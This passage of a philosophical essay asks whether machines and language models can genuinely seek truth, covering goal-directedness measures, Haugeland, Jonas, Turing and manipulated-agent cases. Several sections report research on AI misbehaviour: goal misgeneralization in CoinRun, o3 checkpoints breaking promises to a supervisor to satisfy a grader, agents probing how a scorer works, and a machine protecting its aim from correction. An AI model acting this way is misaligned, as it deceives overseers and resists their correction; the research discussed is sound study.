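The last row shows a limit of the measure. A machine stuck on one answer gets a perfect score if the goal is to print that answer. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any system without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. An investigator therefore has to choose a goal outside the system's output, and a low score may mean only that she chose the wrong one.

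They tried the measure on a simulated agent that walks along a grid towards a goal while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. The score fell as the agent made more random moves. It also fell when they made the goal area larger, even though the agent played perfectly, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming at the goal.

The formula still doesn't separate aims from skill. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has. They tested models on parts of a task and used the results to work out how well each should do on the whole task. A model that reads flame colours perfectly when asked, but guesses the salt after one careless look, would have the skill and not use it. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed in this sense.

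Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Behaviour often fits several goals, or a goal so vague that it is unclear what would count as pursuing it, and they think looking inside the system raises similar problems. They are right about some cases, as Dennett would have agreed, but it doesn't follow that every attribution of a goal is equally good. For example, the machine that is stuck on "sodium chloride" scores zero for naming the salt no matter who calculates the score.

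In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal states of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. They gave it text maps of grids with walls and asked it to walk to a goal square one move at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grids didn't significantly change its performance. When it needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. But when they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training had taught it to associate keys with progress in games. So we can predict the model's behaviour well, but not completely, by assuming that it wants to reach the goal.

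They also trained a second network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were blurry but usually put the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were poor on the real map were among the best moves on the reconstructed one. This is the kind of explanation Dennett had in mind, in which a foolish act makes sense given a false belief.

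The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so some matches would occur by luck. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real map (about 87%) better than the reconstructed one (82.5%). Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they reduced each blurry position to a single square. When they altered the model's internal activity, its choice of moves changed only if they altered every layer at once. They therefore do not claim to have shown that the reconstructed map causes the moves. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes further intervention tests to distinguish systems that store a goal from those that only appear to have one.

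### Why language models are harder than dogs

Smith and colleagues accept Dennett's approach but argue that language models are harder to interpret than animals. They describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets one work out the third. If a hungry dog scratches at a cupboard, it probably believes there is food inside. This works because biologists know roughly what animals want, which is mostly to eat, escape, fight and mate. Nobody knows what a language model wants, if it wants anything. Saying that it wants to reduce its training error is like saying that a dog wants to maximise its genetic fitness, which may explain where the dog's behaviour came from but is not something the dog thinks about.

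A second difficulty is that a chatbot acts only by talking. If a man says the ice is safe but walks round the lake, his route is better evidence of what he believes than his words. When a chatbot says that a tube contains potassium carbonate and later says that it contains sodium chloride, there may be no other action to show which statement to take seriously.

The usual remedy with animals is to change the circumstances and see what happens. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly not fooled, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. With a language model, the investigator changes the circumstances by changing the prompt. This may also change what the model believes or lead it to play a part, so it is hard to tell whether the model already had the belief that the experiment seems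 to show.

An AI agent that runs the salt tests gives an investigator more evidence. If it reports that the powder is certainly potassium carbonate, then orders a test whose only use is to distinguish potassium carbonate from potassium chloride, the order is evidence that it is not certain. Smith and colleagues favour studying agents partly for this reason, though they warn that realistic settings also allow more rival explanations of the same act.

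## The view that a seeker must care about the answer

Dennett would say that an agent is seeking the answer if it orders another test because it is still uncertain, and if treating it as a seeker predicts what it does next. Philosophers and biologists from several traditions think this may not be enough. A seeker has to prefer the right answer to one that merely ends the search, and they doubt that anything can have this preference unless the answer matters to it. For example, a parent whose child is lost would refuse a pill that made her sure the child was safe, because she cares where the child is. On this view, a machine could run every test a careful chemist would run and still have nothing at stake in the result.

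### Why computers do not give a damn

The American philosopher John Haugeland gave the view its slogan in *Understanding natural language* (1979), where he complained that computers don't give a damn. Some of the obstacles he discussed involved common sense. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet", readers know that "it" means the raincoat, since a wet bathtub is no reason to leave a coat there. Programs of the time struggled with such sentences, but language models seldom do.

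Haugeland thought that stories about guilt, shame or embarrassment posed a deeper problem. According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, he held that such stories make sense only to someone with a sense of self, which experience can diminish or enlarge. A translator who puts an embarrassing anecdote into German has to see what was embarrassing about it.

The argument has three premises: following such a story requires grasping what is at stake for the people in it, only someone with something at stake can grasp this, and computers have nothing at stake. The argument depends most on the second premise, which is harder to defend now that language models translate embarrassing anecdotes quite well. A defender can reply that the models owe this skill to millions of writers who had been embarrassed. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025), which applies his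 essay to language models, argues that care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible. It rejects theories that treat care as an addition to a capacity for language that machines might already share with us.

Even if Haugeland was right about it, embarrassment has little to do with which salt is in a tube. His later work, on truth, is more relevant.

### Being ready to give things up

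*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* describes two kinds of skill that Haugeland distinguished in "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998). A mundane skill lets a chess player recognise a bishop or a chemist recognise a lilac flame. A constitutive skill lets them tell whether what they recognise fits the standards of the game or the science. Haugeland thought that a creature with only mundane skills could respond to things reliably, as a frog does to flies, but its responses would not be about objects in the full sense. That requires some combinations of results to count as impossible, so that the world can show a whole practice to be wrong.

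Suppose a powder turns the flame lilac and fizzes in acid, but stays dry in damp air. None of the four salts does all this. The chemist can repeat the tests or check whether she is doing them properly. If the results persist, she has to give up the assumption that the tube holds one of the four. Occasionally chemists have had to give up a whole theory. The phlogiston theory held that a burning metal loses phlogiston, yet metals gain weight when they burn. Some chemists saved the theory by supposing that phlogiston had negative weight, but most eventually abandoned it.

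Haugeland called the attitude behind this an existential commitment. The chemist insists that her findings make sense within her practice, so she must be prepared to drop the practice if they can't. She would lack the commitment if she ignored results that didn't fit, or if she gave up chemistry after one odd reading.

The method of maximising expected information gain does not include such a commitment. Suppose each of the three tests errs one time in ten, whichever salt is present, and the machine starts with a probability of 0.25 for each salt. After seeing lilac, fizzing and a dry powder, it gives 0.32 each to potassium chloride, sodium carbonate and potassium carbonate, and 0.04 to sodium chloride. Each of the three leading answers implies that a different test was wrong. If the machine runs every test ten times with the same results, and treats the errors as independent, it gives each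 of the three a probability of a third. Yet each now implies that one test failed ten times running, and the chance of that is one in ten billion. A chemist would have stopped trusting the list long before. Potassium bicarbonate, which isn't on it, explains all the results.

A machine with an added rule for replacing a failed list would also stop trusting that list. Commitment may, then, be only a disposition to revise at the right moments. Haugeland would have disagreed. *Two Dogmas of Rationalism*, one of his last essays, argues that integrity and commitment matter in science as well as in love, and that philosophers miss this if they reduce the mind to the intellect. His argument about truth needs the premise that only someone who cares about a practice can be ready to give it up. The machine is ready to give up something, but its rule covers only one kind of misfit. The rule would not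 help if the results fitted well because someone had swapped the labels on the reagents.

### Reckoning and judgment

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "reasoning is but reckoning", which Haugeland called the earliest expression of the computational view of thought. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith used the same word for what computers do well. His talk *Reckoning and Judgment* defines reckoning as calculative rationality, and judgment as dispassionate, deliberative thought that is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation. Smith did not think that anything in AI, as then conceived, came close to judgment. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, about his 2019 book, explains that he blamed the way algorithms engage with the world, not a shortage of computing power.

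For Smith, someone with judgment treats her representations as answerable to a world beyond them and revises them when they conflict with it. If a sensor records "yellow", a reckoning system calculates with that value, while a person with judgment takes it as a sign, which may mislead, of what is in the tube. Reynolds's corrective control provides much of this without any mention of ethics, but it doesn't provide a sense of what the situation calls for. Suppose the powder came from a kitchen where a child has just swallowed some of it. A person with judgment would phone a doctor before starting the second test, even though that wasn't on the list of options.

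*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) objects that Smith's conception is highly idealised, and that its implications for how people should use AI are less clear than he suggests. The conception also seems too strong as a condition for seeking the truth. A technician who runs careful tests all day without thinking about their ethical setting is surely trying to find out what is in the tubes.

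### The argument from life

In 1953 the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas attacked the account of purpose as feedback. He distinguished serving a purpose from having one. A torpedo that steers towards a ship serves the purpose of the people who launched it but has no purpose of its own. It senses and moves like an animal, but an animal moves towards what it senses because it wants something, and Jonas thought the cyberneticians had left this out. He traced wanting to metabolism. Unlike a stone, which goes on existing if nothing disturbs it, an organism dies if it stops replacing the matter it is made of.

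According to this argument, a thing has a purpose only if something matters to it, and things matter only to a being that must act to go on existing. The torpedo need not, so it has no purpose. The argument depends mostly on the connection between mattering and staying alive. *Naturalized Teleology* (2023) says that Jonas based the reality of purpose on phenomenology, the study of experience as the subject lives it, and not on scientific explanation. If so, he was extending to other organisms what people know from their own case, and someone who doubts that bacteria have concerns will find little in the argument to change her mind.

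It is also doubtful that caring requires mortality. If a chemist took a drug that made her immortal, she would presumably still care which salt was in the tube. A follower of Jonas could reply that only a mortal creature could have come to care. But this reply makes caring depend on a creature's history, so Swampman is a problem for it too.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo found a different gap in 2005. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had described living things as autopoietic, which means that they keep producing their own parts and boundary. But a system either produces itself or falls apart, so autopoiesis alone doesn't make one situation better than another for a bacterium that survives in both. Di Paolo added adaptivity, an organism's ability to register that it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive and to act before it reaches them. For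 a bacterium that swims towards sugar before it starves, some of the situations it can survive are therefore better than others.

*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) applies three conditions for agency that Di Paolo helped formulate. An agent must make itself into a distinct individual, act by its own norms, and be the main source of its interaction with its surroundings. The paper concludes that language models fail the first two conditions and at best partly meet the third. But it also allows that habits can ground agency as metabolism does. A chemist's habit of checking her results has little to do with staying alive, and it lasts only if she keeps practicing it.

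If caring can rest on habits, machines might be capable of it. In a simulation that Di Paolo published in 2000, robots evolved to steer towards lights. The connections in each robot's network changed only when the activity of the network's units left a certain range. Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors, which had never happened during their evolution. The robots turned away from the lights at first, but some eventually approached them again. Approaching lights had become part of what kept their networks stable. But Di Paolo himself had decided that a good network was one that stayed in range and found lights.

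### Whether relevance can be calculated

A group around the biologist Johannes Jaeger uses the argument from life to set a limit on computation. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, start from the uses of ordinary objects. An engine block drives a car, but it can also serve as a paperweight, and its corners can crack coconuts. Nobody can list all its uses, and none of them follows from another, since a paperweight has to be heavy but doesn't need hard corners. They argue that an algorithm can only recombine the objects and properties its program defines, so it cannot improvise as people and crows do. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, add that set theory does not apply to such opportunities for action, which biologists and psychologists call affordances.

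Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, extend the argument from uses to relevance in general. Before anyone can solve a problem, she has to pick out what bears on it. They hold that all organisms can do this and that no algorithm can, for roughly four reasons:

1. Nobody can list in advance everything that might be relevant in a situation.
2. An algorithm works only within a frame of defined features and operations, which a programmer has to provide.
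3. An algorithm for choosing the frame would need a frame of its own, and so on without end.
4. Things are relevant only in relation to goals, and only a living thing, which makes itself and can die, has goals of its own.

The regress in the third reason would also trap organisms if they chose by rules. Jaeger and colleagues argue that a bacterium escapes it because countless generations of trial and error gave it the habit of swimming towards sugar, without it needing to be aware of anything. But training a network is also a long run of trial and error. Roli and colleagues had written that an AI agent's actions do not come from "the historicity of internal organization". A LessWrong discussion, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, replies that a trained model has gigabytes of exactly that in its weights.

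A fixed frame is less restrictive than it sounds. A camera has a fixed number of pixels, yet it can photograph things its designers never imagined. Roli and colleagues accept that an algorithm could find the coconut trick if it had the facts that engine blocks have hard corners and that hard corners break coconuts. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance*, a review of robotics, assumes that a robot could calculate new uses from what it has learned about objects and actions. A chemist who finds the acid missing may think of using vinegar from the staff kitchen. A language model trained on a great deal of text about vinegar may well suggest it too.

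The argument therefore depends on the fourth reason. Roli and colleagues themselves trace the limitation to the fact that algorithms "cannot want anything". The claim about relevance thus depends on the claim about goals and gives it no support. Jaeger and colleagues also accept that an algorithm can mimic the process of judging relevance, though never completely. *Realize What Matters* (2026) translates the theory of relevance they start from, which Jaeger's co-author John Vervaeke developed, into computational principles for organising large amounts of text. Jaeger and colleagues could call the result mimicry however well it worked. On the podcast Brain Inspired, Jaeger still presents the ability to judge which problem is worth solving as a basic difference between organisms and AI.

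### Robots with something to lose

Even if only things that can perish care about anything, engineers could build machines that can perish. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots, made of soft materials full of sensors, that would register damage and regulate their own condition. What happened to such a robot might be good or bad for it. *Emergence of Organisms* describes hypothetical floor-sweeping robots that must recharge to keep going. One gets a dent that happens to fit the bumps near the charging sockets, so it reaches the sockets sooner. The dent is an advantage to the robot even though no designer planned it.

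Jaeger and colleagues would answer that motivation supplied from outside only imitates real motivation, and that a robot that repairs itself still does not make itself. It isn't obvious why that should matter so much, since a woman with an artificial hip did not make all her parts either.

A bigger difficulty is that an agent can care about surviving without caring about the truth. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed in 2014 that an agent's reward for an action should be how much closer the action brings its body to a healthy state. In a simple version, suppose a robot's battery is at 40% and should be at 70%. Charging it to 60% earns a reward of 20. Using an acid test to identify a salt drains 6 points of charge, so it earns −6, and naming the salt earns nothing. The robot will therefore charge its battery instead of testing the salt.

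The chemist could give the robot 10 points of charge for each salt it names correctly. When two equally likely salts remain, guessing gains 5 points on average. Testing first gains only 4, because the test uses 6 points. Because the robot has charge to lose, it guesses instead of finding out which salt it has.

A stake in the answer can also distort people's search for it by affecting when they stop. In an experiment Peter Ditto and David Lopez reported in 1992, students dipped a strip of paper in their saliva to test for an enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour. Students who believed that no change meant they had the deficiency waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them repeated the test, than students who believed that no change meant they were healthy. Jaeger and colleagues themselves remark that people revise their expectations only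 when the errors become too large to ignore.

Ziva Kunda's 1990 review of research on motivated reasoning distinguishes wanting a particular conclusion from wanting to be accurate. People who expect to have to justify a judgment, for example, tend to examine the evidence more thoroughly. So a seeker needs to care about being right, whatever the answer turns out to be. Haugeland and Smith had this kind of caring in mind. A metabolism doesn't supply it, because a creature with a great deal at stake can still prefer a false belief that comforts it. The argument from life may still explain how anything came to matter to anyone.

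### Whether only conscious states have content

Roli and colleagues note that philosophers have often linked the question of machine wanting to consciousness, and cite Searle. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle argued that a state has content of its own only if it is conscious or could become so. On this view, a sleeping chemist still believes that potassium burns lilac, since she could bring the belief to mind. Searle's argument rests on how a person thinks of what she wants. A cook may want baking soda without wanting sodium bicarbonate, because she doesn't know that they are the same thing. She wants the powder under one aspect and not another. Searle thought that only her conscious point of view could settle which aspect it was, and that no outside description of her neurons or behaviour could. Other philosophers have since defended related views under the name "phenomenal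 intentionality".

If they are right, an unconscious salt machine has no state that could be wrong in its own right, however well it corrects itself. But the crucial premise, that outside facts leave the aspect open, is doubtful. The cook will reach for a tin marked "baking soda" and walk past a jar marked "sodium bicarbonate". A machine with separate, unconnected records for the two names would do the same. Searle could say that such behaviour is only evidence of the aspect, and it is hard to see what would settle this. In any case, the view excludes machines only if they cannot be conscious. Consciousness would not guarantee caring either, since someone can be wide awake and have no interest in the tube.

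### Caring and acting as if one cared

Imagine a salt machine that chooses informative tests, drops its answer when the evidence goes against it, draws up a new list of candidates when nothing fits, and keeps testing even when a guess would earn more. It acts as if it cared what is in the tube, but Harry Frankfurt's essay "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982) suggests what it might still lack. A desire can last through inertia, but a person who cares about something also wants to go on caring about it, and will protect her concern if it weakens. Suppose an engineer says she will adjust the machine so that plausible names satisfy it. A machine that only had the habit of testing would have no reason to object, while one that cared might ask to finish this tube first. Engineers may not want a machine that cares in this way, because an aim is harder to correct when the machine protects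 it.

Wanting to go on caring could just be a more complicated disposition. Someone who thinks that caring involves more than dispositions would have to say that things go well or badly for the seeker, or that the seeker feels something. This may be true of caring, but it is less clearly true of seeking. The bored tax inspector in Daniel Friedman's account is trying to find out whether the figures are right, even though she feels no interest in the books and might never suffer for a mistake.

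Caring about the answer makes a practical difference, because a seeker who cares watches for more kinds of error. A chemist who cares which salt is in the tube will also notice, without being told to look, that a reagent bottle has the wrong cap, that the burner smells odd, or that a colleague is acting suspiciously. A machine trained to distrust bad flame readings might notice none of these things. Experiments can measure how many kinds of error a machine watches for, but no number of trials would convince someone who believes that caring is a feeling that the machine cares.

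## Whether a machine's aims and questions can be its own

The chemist who builds a salt machine gives it its aim, so a critic may say that the search is hers and the machine only carries it out. Whether the critic is right depends on what it means for an aim to be a machine's own, and this has at least three senses. An aim can be a machine's own because nobody assigned it, as when the machine starts testing a powder no one asked about. It can be the machine's own because it is stable and controls what the machine does, so the machine keeps testing even when the chemist hints at the answer she would like. Or the machine may endorse the aim, meaning it would keep the aim after considering whether to.

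### An implanted curiosity

Philosophers of free will often use stories about manipulated people, and these stories raise problems for all three senses. *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* retells a case by Alfred Mele, as adapted by Matt King. Ann is an exceptionally industrious philosopher. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but prefers other pursuits and does only as much work as she must. Their dean has psychologists find out what motivates Ann, and neuroscientists then implant Ann's hierarchy of values in Beth.

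Afterwards Beth works hard and willingly, yet many people judge that she is not free, or not responsible for what she does. Compatibilists hold that people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do. If implanted values make Beth unfree, compatibilists have to explain why values from genes and upbringing leave anyone else free.

Suppose Ann and Beth are chemists. Ann is curious about what things are made of because her father did experiments with her at the kitchen table. Beth has the same curiosity because a neuroscientist implanted it last night.

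If an aim is someone's own only when nobody assigned it, Ann's aims may be no more her own than Beth's, since Ann's father meant her to become curious. By this standard, a good deal of human curiosity would not be people's own. The standard also gives an odd result in a variation where a machine that no one designed sends out random radio signals, which happen to give a man his character and values. Nobody assigned him his aims, but he hardly seems freer than Beth. Garnett, in *Freedom and Indoctrination* (2015), still considers independence from other people's wills important and uses it to explain what is wrong with indoctrination, but he does not think moral responsibility requires it.

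If an aim is someone's own when it is stable and controls what she does, Beth does better. Her curiosity gets her out of bed and into the laboratory, as Ann's does. Damage to her capacities for thought and choice might still count against her. According to Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, incompatibilists think that manipulated people seem unfree because they lack ultimate control over their actions, while many compatibilists think it is because the manipulation has harmed these capacities. The compatibilists' explanation suggests checking whether Beth could give up her curiosity if she had a good reason to. Mele discusses "unsheddable" values, which a person cannot get rid of. If Beth went on testing powders while the building burned, her curiosity would be stable and would control what she did, but it would look more like a compulsion than an interest. So an aim can be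 too stable to be someone's own in any sense worth wanting. It has to give way to good enough reasons, as Ann's would if she discovered that she preferred astronomy.

A thorough neuroscientist could implant a person's endorsement of a desire along with the desire itself, so endorsement may be a less demanding sense of having one's own aims than it first seems. Harry Frankfurt's account of free will, as Taylor Cyr presents it, requires this endorsement. The person must want a certain desire to be the one that moves her. In 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019), Beth is manipulated so that she wants to study and also wants to want to study. Some compatibilists respond that responsibility also requires a history without manipulation, and others accept that Beth is responsible.

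Endorsement would be better evidence if rejection had been possible. Someone could tell Beth about the procedure and give her a month to think it over, and tell Ann that her father had always hoped she would take over his pharmacy. If both keep their curiosity, they differ only in their history. Even that difference disappears with what Mele calls instant agents, imaginary beings who, like Swampman, have no history.

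All these arguments are about freedom and responsibility, which are different from seeking. When Beth holds a powder in a flame on the morning after the procedure, she is trying to find out what it is. It would be strange to deny that she wants the answer, even if one doubts that she deserves credit for her diligence. So an aim that somebody installed seems to be enough for seeking the truth, as long as it controls what the seeker does and can respond to reasons. The same should hold for a machine. Endorsement is harder to establish in a machine. A language model's statement that it is glad to be testing salts is weak evidence, because the model learned from people's writing, and people often write such things.

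### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing (1950) had already made the point about upbringing in reply to Lovelace, who thought the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. He asked who can be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", or the result of following well-known general principles.

Turing also considered the complaint that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he calculated what to expect in a hurried, slipshod way. He expected critics to reply that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and did the machine no credit. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act. That seems right, but it shows how little surprise proves. Babbage's guests were surprised by an engine that was only following its settings.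 Turing's better point was that people wrongly imagine they grasp all the consequences of a fact as soon as they grasp it, and so undervalue the work of drawing them out.

Turing's more serious answer was a machine that learns. He proposed writing a program to imitate a child's mind, with little built in and much left to learn, and then educating it, rather than writing one to imitate an adult's. A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat whatever it had just done, and a punishment signal would make it less likely. These signals carry little information, so the teacher would also give orders in a symbolic language. Turing built one such child machine and taught it a few things, but he admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

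Turing expected a learning machine's teacher to know little about what was going on inside it. The teacher knows the fixed rules by which the machine learns, but may not know the rules it has picked up by following them. It would then be strange to say that the machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

Turing's proposal answers Peirce's doubt that a machine could choose between procedures. Turing saw that such choices separate a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, and suggested that rules could guide a machine in making them, such as a rule against using a method once another has proved quicker. The machine's teacher might supply some of these rules, and the machine might work out others from experience.

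Turing offers less of an answer to Peirce's charge that a machine cannot find its own problems. He described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and his example of an order is "Do your homework now". The pupil may find its own way of doing the homework, but someone else has set it. The remark about the planted seed helps a little, because people also learn from others which problems are worth their time, so having had a teacher doesn't rule out initiative. But that doesn't show that Turing's pupil would ever set problems for itself, which is what Peirce had in mind when he called initiative "the principal labor".

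### Learning the wrong aim

Peirce also said that the difficulty with a balloon is that it has too much initiative. A learning machine can pose a similar difficulty, because it may learn an aim its designers did not choose.

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent that starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It received a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They found the same kind of failure in other games.

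| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with shapes | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys, reward for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

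Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, to distinguish it from a loss of skill. An agent that falls into the lava has failed to generalize its skill, while one that runs expertly past the coin has generalized its skill but not the intended goal. They define the distinction exactly by using Orseau and colleagues' calculation of whether behaviour better fits an agent pursuing some goal or a mere device. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the test reward is low but the behaviour fits an agent better.

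The agent's training did not distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level. The frog's flies raised the same difficulty, but nobody can rerun the frog's evolution, whereas an experimenter can change the agent's training by moving the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level would go after coins placed anywhere.

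An agent's success rate can be a poor guide to its aim. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could easily come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so its success rate doesn't show that it usually wanted the coin.

Part of the trouble is that training rewards average performance. Suppose the coin is out of its usual place in one training level in a thousand. An agent that ignores it there and gets it everywhere else averages 9.99 points a level instead of 10, so training does little to correct it. An alternative is to use regret, the gap between the agent's reward on a level and the best possible reward. This agent's regret on the odd level is the full 10 points, so a method designed to keep the worst regret small will concentrate on that level. *Mitigating Goal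 Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows mathematically that an agent pursuing the wrong goal can come close to the best average reward, but not to the smallest possible worst-case regret. In simple grid worlds, standard training on varied levels still produced wrong goals. Regret-based methods were more resistant to this, though they did not always find the behaviour that the theory calls for.

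Running to the right is the agent's own aim in the sense that nobody assigned it, and it controls what the agent does. Yet it hardly seems an achievement, since it came from a quirk in the design of the levels. A salt machine could go wrong in the same way. If every tube in training carried a correct label, the machine might learn to find out what the label was instead of identifying the salt, and it would later read the label just as carefully when it was wrong. That aim would belong more to the machine than to the chemist, but it would make the machine worse at seeking the truth.

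Language models can acquire an aim of this kind from being scored by an automated grader during training. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with those preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

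They used two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. The later version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 other coding evaluations, the model also became more likely, on average, to side with the grader as training went on, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. So the model was not simply becoming easier for anyone to influence. The released model may well behave differently, because these versions had no safety training. The method also can't show whether the model pursued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

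Højmark and colleagues changed a belief that matters only to something that cares about the grader, and the behaviour changed with it. This comes close to a direct test of whether an aim controls behaviour. The evaluation organisation METR concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents in one test had seemed driven mainly to learn how the scorer worked, a question nobody had set them.

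### Who chooses the questions

When a salt machine switches from the flame test to the damp-air test, it takes up the new question of whether the powder will get wet. It can calculate the value of this question because the answer helps with the question it already has. It cannot calculate in this way whether the tube was worth investigating in the first place. Peirce could have accepted that the machine chose its own tests and still held that it had not found its own problem.

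Most of the recent systems that do research choose questions only within a task. Amayuelas and colleagues discuss the AI Scientist, which generates and tests research hypotheses, and AlphaEvolve, which rewrites programs to raise a score. These systems decide which candidate to examine next, but people define the problem and the measure of success. People choose the data for AutoDiscovery, described in 2026, but don't give it a research goal. A language model estimates how likely a hypothesis is before and after an experiment on real data. The system treats a large change in the estimate as a reward, which guides its search for further hypotheses.

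Suppose a chemist gave ten years of laboratory records to a system that looks for surprising patterns. Without anyone suggesting it, the system might ask whether potassium salts are misidentified more often in wet weather. It might also find that most broken bottles arrive on Thursdays. The second finding could be just as surprising but hardly matter, so the system still needs some other way to tell which findings are important.

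Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that selecting a problem is a different kind of task from solving one. Their example is the search for solid materials that could replace the liquid in batteries. A system can look for a material that conducts ions well, is easy to manufacture, or can be recycled. Someone has to judge which of these problems is holding the field back, and the system "simply inherits" that judgment. They also point out that researchers with AI tools drift towards whatever is easy to measure. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics under study shrank by 4.63%. This is evidence about how people with these tools choose problems, and it doesn't show that a machine could not choose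 well.

Nor do people choose their questions from nowhere. Monosov (2026), in *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems*, proposes that the value of a question to an inquirer is

V = ψI − λC + τL − φO

I is the value of reducing uncertainty now, C is the cost of asking, L is the value of what the answer may lead to later, and O is the value of leaving the question open. The weights ψ, λ, τ and φ set how much each counts. Suppose the salt question scores 2 for I, 1 for C and 0 for L, while the question of why one supplier's samples keep arriving dirty scores 1, 3 and 6. Let ψ and λ be 1 and ignore O. If τ is 0.25, the salt question is worth 1 and the supplier question −0.5. If τ is 1, the salt question is still worth 1, but the supplier question is worth 4.

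A machine could do this sum, so the difficulty lies in the weights. Monosov suggests that a person's weights shift with the questions she has already pursued, the tools she can afford and what her peers are asking. This is a framework presented without new data, but if it is roughly right, nobody's questions are free of outside influence. A machine whose weights shifted with its own investigations could then have its own questions in much the same sense as a person does. Its designers would have set the starting weights and the rule for changing them, as parents and genes do for a child.

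In practice, people still make most of the choices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announces that the company has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It adds that "People still set our research priorities" and judge which ideas and results to pursue. When the company sorted its coding agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is the company's own measurement, and the amount of text is a poor guide to importance, since a decision to drop a project can take one line. The measurement also reflects a division of labour that people have chosen, perhaps for good reasons, so it cannot show what the agents would do if people left the choice to them.

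A seeker can do without that choice, as detectives do when they take the cases they are given. But a good detective can also reject a question that rests on a false assumption. If she is asked who murdered a man and finds that he fell, she reports the fall. One day a salt machine's tube will contain baking soda, so the machine needs at least that much initiative.

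## Whether language models are guided by truth or by plausibility

A language model may report that a tube contains baking soda because the test results point to it, or only because chemists often write such reports. If models only ever made reports for the second reason, they would not be seeking the truth, even if they had aims and questions of their own, because the contents of the tube would not affect what they reported.

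### Bullshit in Frankfurt's sense

In "On Bullshit" (1986), Harry Frankfurt describes a Fourth of July orator who praises the divine guidance of the country's founders. The orator wants his listeners to think he is a patriot. He isn't trying to mislead them about American history, and for his purpose it doesn't matter whether what he says about the founders is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, a bullshitter can ignore it and may say true things by accident. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt on the bullshitter: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise."

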